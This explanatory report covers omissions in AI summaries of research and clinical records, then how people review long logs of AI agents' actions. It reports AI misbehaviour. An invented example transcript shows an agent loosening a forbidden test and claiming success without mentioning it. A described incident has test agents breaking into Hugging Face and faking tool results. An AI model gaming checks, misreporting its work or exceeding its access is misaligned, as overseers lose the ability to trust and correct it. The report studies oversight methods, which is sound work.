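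### Dropped conditions in summaries of research

A summary can change the meaning of a finding by leaving out a few words. Suppose researchers find that a drug relieved pain in 60 adults with mild arthritis over four weeks. The summary "The drug relieves arthritis pain" omits the number of patients, the severity of their illness and the length of the trial, so its claim is much broader than the researchers' finding.

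In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made claims broader than the originals supported, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but all ten date from 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current models.

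A missing condition is easier to catch than a missing fact, because the reader can compare the summary's sentence with the paper. But a reader who knows nothing about the trial has little reason to suspect that a condition was left out.

### Can models detect what is missing?

If one model leaves something out, another could check its work. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested this ability in a simple form. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

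F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model names eight, seven of them correctly, its precision is 87.5%, its recall is 70% and its F1 is 78%. The best model averaged 71% across the three kinds of text, and no model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers tested three of the models on inserted lines instead of missing ones, F1 was about 99% for poems and at least 86% for code. Fu and colleagues suspect that a missing line gives a model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of a text against one another, nothing to attend to. Scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder.

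Part of this result no longer holds for newer models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on how the researchers rebuilt the test. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold the top four places on the AbsenceBench leaderboard in *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what current models can do.

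Finding missing lines is also easier than checking a summary, because an ordinary program can compare two texts line by line. A summary rewords its source, so a checker has to recognize the same fact in different words. When Karkehabadi and colleagues allowed for paraphrase, their method for detecting omissions scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran a more realistic test. They took accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each by adding, altering or removing one fact. A model then scored the notes against the transcript. When the researchers had added or altered a fact, the model scored the flawed copy lower than the accurate note 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the instructions. When they had removed one, it did so 50% to 63% of the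 time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each note was judged on its own, as it would be in practice, the best scoring method flagged 8.3% of the notes that lacked a fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain.

Checking worked better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This turns the vague question of whether anything is missing into many specific ones. Two versions of this method gave the following results.

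| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Both steps in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If 30 of 100 notes lacked an important fact, the second method would flag 11 of them and wrongly flag 4 of the 70 complete notes. Neither method worked when the removed fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. Most of the weaker methods ran without extra reasoning time, to keep costs realistic, so this test may understate what models can do.

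A stronger model did not solve the problem in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026). GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some containing a wrong item and some lacking a right one. In one set of tests, it detected 94% of the wrong items and 64% of the missing ones, but it also made needless removals 64% of the time and needless additions 54% of the time. After subtracting these needless edits, it beat indiscriminate editing by 30 percentage points for wrong items and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance. It added items more readily than the weaker models but was no better at finding the right ones.

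### Summaries of summaries

Software often summarizes a long record in parts and then summarizes those summaries, and each round can lose information. *TreeReader* (2025) describes a tool that does this with research papers, so that a reader can start with a short overview and open more detailed layers below it.

Suppose a record contains 20 important items, and each has a 97% chance of surviving one round of summarizing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive is

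- after one layer: 0.97²⁰ = 54%
- after two layers: 0.97⁴⁰ = 30%

On average, the reader loses 0.6 of the 20 items after one layer of summary and 1.2 after two. For a 90% chance of keeping all 20 through two layers, each item would need a 99.7% chance of surviving each layer.

The independence assumption is doubtful because a model that skips a whole document loses several items together. Losses may therefore be rarer but larger. If each item has a 97% chance of surviving a layer, the chance that all 20 survive it can range from 40%, if the model never loses two items at once, to 97%, if it always loses them all together. Items that survive the first layer may be the ones the model ranks highest, which would help them survive the second, but the second summary usually has less room.

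One of Asgari and colleagues' experiments shows the danger of adding an intermediate step. The model first extracted a list of facts from each transcript, then wrote the note from the list. Across 25 notes, this produced 47 major omissions and 25 major inventions, compared with 24 and 4 for an earlier version that wrote the note directly. Fox and colleagues also had a model list facts, but they used the list to check a finished note, so leaving a fact off the list did not remove it from the note.

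A summary that software keeps rewriting can lose a fact gradually. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favorite skincare brand, through a summary that the model gpt-6-luna updated after every session. After session 8, the brand was at word 136 of 340, or 40% of the way through. By session 30, it was at word 1,164 of 1,255, or 93%. The next few rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut text from the end, regardless of its importance, and the brand disappeared.

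Summaries tend to lose exact figures, exceptions and distinctions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds negations and rejected options to the details at risk. It also explains that a summary can never contain more information about the answer to a question than the original does. If the software discards the original before anyone asks the question, even a better model cannot recover an answer that the summary left out.

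Designers can limit the loss of information by adding new notes without rewriting old ones, as *ConCise* (2026) recommends, although the notes then keep growing. They can also keep the full record, so that software can retrieve a detail when someone needs it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that without the full record, errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. The paper notes that common benchmarks do not measure this.

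### What readers notice

Physicians also miss omissions. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed machine-drafted messages to patients that contained deliberate errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, whereas the models, which reviewed a different kind of text, were worse at detecting omissions than other errors. A reader with an independent 30% chance of catching each of three omissions has a 34% chance (0.7³) of missing them all.

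Readers can discover an omission by opening the source, but it is less clear how often they do. Kahl and colleagues collected physicians' comments during a trial before the tool's launch but did not record which notes the physicians opened. Some physicians rated a summary positively and then described its shortcomings in a comment, so simple ratings may miss problems that readers have noticed.

Other studies suggest that readers often rely on what they are given without looking further. Students using the fisheye view spent less time on the passages the software had shrunk, and the university's security analysts accepted every "harmless" verdict from their assistant. A summary hides more than a fisheye view does, because nothing on the screen marks the missing text.

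The risk also depends on who reads the summary. Physicians who have treated a patient for a week may notice that a draft discharge summary lacks a drug they prescribed, but the family doctor who receives the summary has no memory of the treatment to check it against. The system Stanford introduced in one hospital unit in August 2025 has the advantage of e-mailing drafts every morning to the 11 physicians who work there, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The physicians reported less burnout, although they did not save time. TechTarget reports that the researchers still consider the tool's high omission rate its biggest problem.

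### Can software now work out what is important?

Woods and colleagues doubted that software could select the important data, because its designers cannot foresee every context. Their objection was to programs that followed rules written in advance. A language model can read an entire patient record with a question such as "Why is this patient making less urine?", so nobody has to design a kidney screen first. It can connect "ketorolac started" with "output down" even though the entries share no words.

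Stating what matters also makes software's judgments more consistent. Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade the importance of medical details and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, although the models and some of the details also differed between the two comparisons. A summarizer only needs to do better than the alternative, which is often a hurried person. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for public datasets, every one differed materially from its transcript.

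The objection is still strong when the reader does not know what to ask. Before Laurent Kabila emerged as the rebel leader in Zaire, an analyst would probably have asked about the president, the army and the known opposition parties. An accurate summary that answered those questions would have left him out. An operator facing an unfamiliar plant fault has the same problem, because what to ask depends on the diagnosis.

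Asking the model for anything unexpected may not help, because this resembles the open question at which Fox and colleagues' checkers did little better than guessing. The models' low agreement without written criteria also suggests that they cannot reliably judge what matters in general. In Lin and colleagues' study, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini ranked omitted sentences by importance. At least one clinician agreed with 33% of its top choices, compared with 56% for software trained on physicians' past summaries.

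Much of Woods and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply to a language model when a person has asked the right question, but much more of it applies when the task is to find out which question to ask. To test the second case, researchers could hide a decisive but unexpected fact in a long record and compare how many people find it using the record, a summary, or a summary with one of the aids below.

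### Links, questions and lists of omissions

In *TreeReader*, the model attaches a source reference to each key point, which appears when the reader moves the cursor to the end of the point. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries also give the dates of their sources, which would help readers spot outdated statements. Links make invented or distorted statements much easier to check. They do little to help readers find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link, and a reader who finds every link accurate may become too confident that the summary is complete.

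Summaries omit less of what the reader needs when the model is given a specific question to answer. An emergency physician might ask what has changed since the last visit, and a kidney specialist might ask about every drug that could affect the kidneys. The reader can ask again when the situation changes, as long as the software rereads the full record and not an earlier summary. But someone who asks only for evidence of a failing pump will probably receive only that, just as people who used narrow search terms got results that confirmed what they believed. It may help to also ask which readings do not fit a failing pump.

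A list of omissions gives the reader something to check. Lin and colleagues' software learned from 3,500 past hospital stays which sentences in a patient's notes physicians tend to cover in their summaries. It scores every sentence in a new record, keeps the 100 highest, and uses a language model to find which of these the summary does not cover. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. About six of its top ten proposals were worth considering, counting any that either reviewer approved.

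The list has to be selective, because records in the study averaged about 580 sentences and a list of everything omitted would be almost as long as the record. Someone or something must therefore decide again what matters. The 100 highest-scoring sentences included only about half of those that the researchers' labels marked as relevant, though some of the missing ones may have repeated the same facts. The software also learned what is important from physicians' summaries, so it will tend to give low scores to information that physicians usually leave out.

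Designers could add a simpler list of the documents that no sentence in the summary draws on. This list requires no judgment of importance, and the software can compile it if it records which documents each sentence uses. For the surgical patient, the list would include Tuesday's drug chart.

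## How can people review long logs of what AI agents did?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcript is the step-by-step record of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. When an agent makes a mistake, the evidence is usually in this record, but reviewers rarely have time to read the whole transcript.

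### What a transcript contains

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program and forbids changes to the program's tests. The table condenses an invented transcript.

| Steps | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | The user's request, including the ban on changing the tests |
| 2–40 | Tool calls and results | The agent opens 35 files, and the full text of each enters the transcript |
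| 41 | Reasoning text | A plan to store results and reuse them |
| 42–120 | Tool calls and results | Edits to the program |
| 121–180 | Tool calls and results | Repeated test runs, in which one test keeps failing |
| 181 | Tool call | A command that loosens the failing test |
| 182 | Result | All tests pass |
| 183 | Message | The program is four times faster and all tests pass |

The final message is true but omits the change to the test. To discover the fault, a reviewer has to find step 181 and connect it with the instruction in step 1.

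*SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that failed runs by search agents averaged 65,100 tokens, or about 49,000 words. Reading a transcript of that length at 240 words a minute would take nearly three and a half hours. According to Transluce, a research organization that makes tools for studying AI systems, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

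### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and the limitations.

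The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, a person would need about 52 hours to read each one and 34 working years to read them all. The message board data was easier to reduce. OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. After software regrouped the fragments, there were about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

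OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. The investigators therefore warned in their draft report that they might be missing important events.

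OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a simpler rule, including every transcript from these hacking tasks that contained the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI agent working for the investigators found the exact action that had written 93 and the likely author of six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although a sample of this size is also consistent with about 95%. They could run this check only because the board was a separate record. A reviewer with only a set of transcripts cannot tell from them which others are missing.

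The larger collection also changed how the investigators interpreted some of the data. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but once they could trace the messages, they learned that it was an agent's name.

The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. They ran twelve sweeps over the whole collection of logs, each looking for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people. The model listed relevant steps and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated steps and a random selection of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

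The sweeps also overloaded the investigators. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. They read many board messages themselves, but the parts of transcripts they read were usually ones an agent had pointed out.

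They also caught some serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early sweep for deception missed that agents had faked some tool call results. After the investigators discovered this in follow-up work, they added a sweep for tampering. As with summaries, the model did better when asked about a specific problem. It found clear evidence of tampering in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but still missed several cases.

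The investigators could not rule out more faked results than the ones they found. Those were small, obvious tests, but a skillful fake might leave no sign in the transcript. The investigators also do not know why many agents stopped at the same time early on July 12. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. The median error in a test was 12 seconds, but some estimates may be off by hours. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, although they noticed no case of it lying.

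Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

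### Locating the step that went wrong

Researchers have tested whether models can find the fault in a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a model identifies that step. For runs with several agents, researchers also measure agent accuracy, which is how often the chosen step belongs to the agent at fault.

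Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made early measurements with Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where it happened. The logs were short, with a median of 32.5 steps for hand-built systems and 10 for software-generated ones (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In a 10-step log, a random guess at the step would be right 10% of the time. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, tested models on 148 large transcripts that people had annotated, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

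Models and methods have both improved since then. *FALAT* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to guide its search, then checks the steps around its answer. On the Who&When logs, it identified the responsible agent and the decisive step more accurately than earlier methods. But the *Mechanistic Study* (October 2026) still describes the results of simply asking a model as poor.

People also have trouble finding the root cause of a failed run. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science tried to do this. In 310 comparisons between two students who had read the same transcript, they named the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. A model as good as these students would therefore match one student's labels only about 40% of the time, so a low step accuracy partly reflects how ambiguous the question is. In the invented transcript,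 one reviewer might blame the plan at step 41, which led to the failing test, while another might blame the loosened test at step 181.

Annotators agreed more in other studies. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators per transcript reached a kappa of 0.91 on one set of tasks but 0.67 on longer runs with more code, even after the researchers dropped transcripts on which no two annotators agreed. People agree more readily on whether a run failed, with kappa ranging from 0.77 to 0.88 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026).

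*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that lets people and models label the steps of a transcript using the same questions. Two models gave the same answer 91% of the time, but this does not show that the answers were right, because models can make the same mistake.

To save time, researchers sometimes have a model read the log first. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed regions where the error might be, and annotators checked each one against the transcript. They could place the error at an earlier step or reject the proposal. An annotator who starts from the proposed regions may be less likely to notice an error elsewhere. The researchers also could not compare annotators, because only one person labeled each transcript.

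### Tools for searching and questioning transcripts

Transluce's tool Docent has a model read each transcript to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Docent then groups the answers, for example by the cause of the problem. Transluce no longer recommends this search and clustering as the main way to use Docent. Users instead ask a coding agent to write a plan that combines database queries with models that read transcripts, and the Docent agent produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

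Such analysis can reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute analyzed transcripts from its own tests and found that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions were to call one every turn. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages included a statement that they could not solve the task with the information provided. Someone who looked only at the scores might have mistaken these failures for a lack of ability.

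*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool with an overview that helps users find their way through long histories. Users can also return to an earlier point in a run, edit a message and continue from there, which lets them test a suspected cause. If a developer corrects the plan at step 41 and the agent then succeeds without touching the tests, the plan was probably the problem. One successful rerun is weak evidence, though, because an agent may behave differently each time.

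Two recent experiments found that people understand transcripts better with a purpose-built display. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the researchers' display and 76% with a coding agent's ordinary logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered 93% correctly with the new interface and 80% with an existing dashboard, and they were faster with the new interface. In both cases the developers tested their own tool with questions they had written. The questions told participants what to look for, whereas a reviewer often does not know whether anything is wrong.

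*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation in three studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web. In the first study, people worked with the agent on three set tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts had wrong results. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

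The researchers then tried three ways of presenting a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

With the final interface, which used the requirements and assumptions, people found errors faster than with the original by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than users of the original interface were, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had 12 participants, so these figures are imprecise, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a good reason to measure accuracy as well as speed and satisfaction.

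### When reviewers check only the code

Many people who supervise coding agents review the finished code instead of the transcript. Developers propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had almost doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the officer's request, software was reviewing a larger share of the pull requests than people were. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

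The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the number of fixes. This may mean that automated review works well or that people had been reviewing more than necessary. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so these figures exclude unnoticed faults. The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, so results may differ at other firms.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with signs of AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026)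 cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Code review also misses anything the agent did that didn't change the code. A reviewer of the invented run could see the loosened test among the changes, but not whether the agent had also opened a file of passwords.

### Sampling for rare faults

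Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts show a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600.

Targeted sampling can do much better. Suppose software flags 200 transcripts, including 7 of the 10 with the fault. The table gives the chance of finding at least one faulty transcript in a sample of 100. The last column assumes a different fault that the software was not looking for. This fault is also present in 10 transcripts, but the software flagged none of them.

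| What the reviewer reads | Expected fault | Unexpected fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 10% | 10% |
| 100 flagged | 99% | 0% |
| 50 flagged and 50 unflagged | 87% | 5% |

The random half of the mixed sample rarely catches an unexpected fault, because it covers only 50 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts. It mainly serves as a rough check on the software. If the reviewer finds no faults in those 50, about 570 of the 9,800 could still be faulty.

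Researchers ran into this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). They expected violations to be rare, so for each benchmark they aimed to have people read 25 transcripts their scanner had flagged and 25 it had not. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner missed had wide margins of error.

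Reviewers can also choose transcripts by signs of trouble, without knowing in advance what fault to look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at runs that hit a token limit or came close to a message limit, and at successes with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. It also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. This lets a reviewer cover more runs, but someone who read only the beginning and end of the invented transcript would miss the loosened test unless they went back at least three steps from the end. Once reviewers find a new kind of fault, they can search the whole collection for it, as the Hugging Face investigators did with tampering.

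### Designing a display for transcripts

A better transcript display might follow Woods and colleagues' constraints, such as organizing the data before selecting any of it and keeping the unselected data within reach.

The display could group steps by goal. The 183 steps of the invented run would appear under a few headings, such as "Read the code," "Rewrite it" and "Deal with the failing test," and the reviewer could open any of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Magentic-UI grouped actions under the steps of a plan and included summaries, but its users still missed errors. The flowchart results also suggest that a tidy view of the process can make a wrong answer more convincing. Headings should therefore describe what the agent did, such as "Changed a test until it passed," and not just what it was trying to achieve.

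There is better evidence for marking steps that depart from the instructions. For the ban on changing tests, a simple rule could highlight any command that alters a test file, which would mark step 181. Vaguer instructions need more judgment. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy, software checks every step against them, and another model judges the results. This helped a model locate errors, but that such marks would help a person is still an inference. In the closest test with people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' list of requirements and assumptions made participants faster but not clearly more accurate.

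Each heading, mark and summary should link directly to the original step, so that a reviewer can compare the agent's account with the actual command and its result. Docent's citations and Magentic-UI's links from actions to screenshots work this way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display built around citations, and it did moderately well. But the pizza customer could have looked at the cart and did not, so a link helps only if something prompts the reviewer to follow it.

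Finally, the display could show what nobody has read. Within one transcript, it could shade the steps a person has opened differently from those only a model has processed. For a collection, it could report, for example, that software scanned all 10,000 transcripts and that people opened 100 and read 12 to the end. This idea is inferred from studies of summaries and searches, in which people rarely noticed what was missing. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar in prose by listing the sweeps whose results they had barely read, so readers know where a second look would be most useful.
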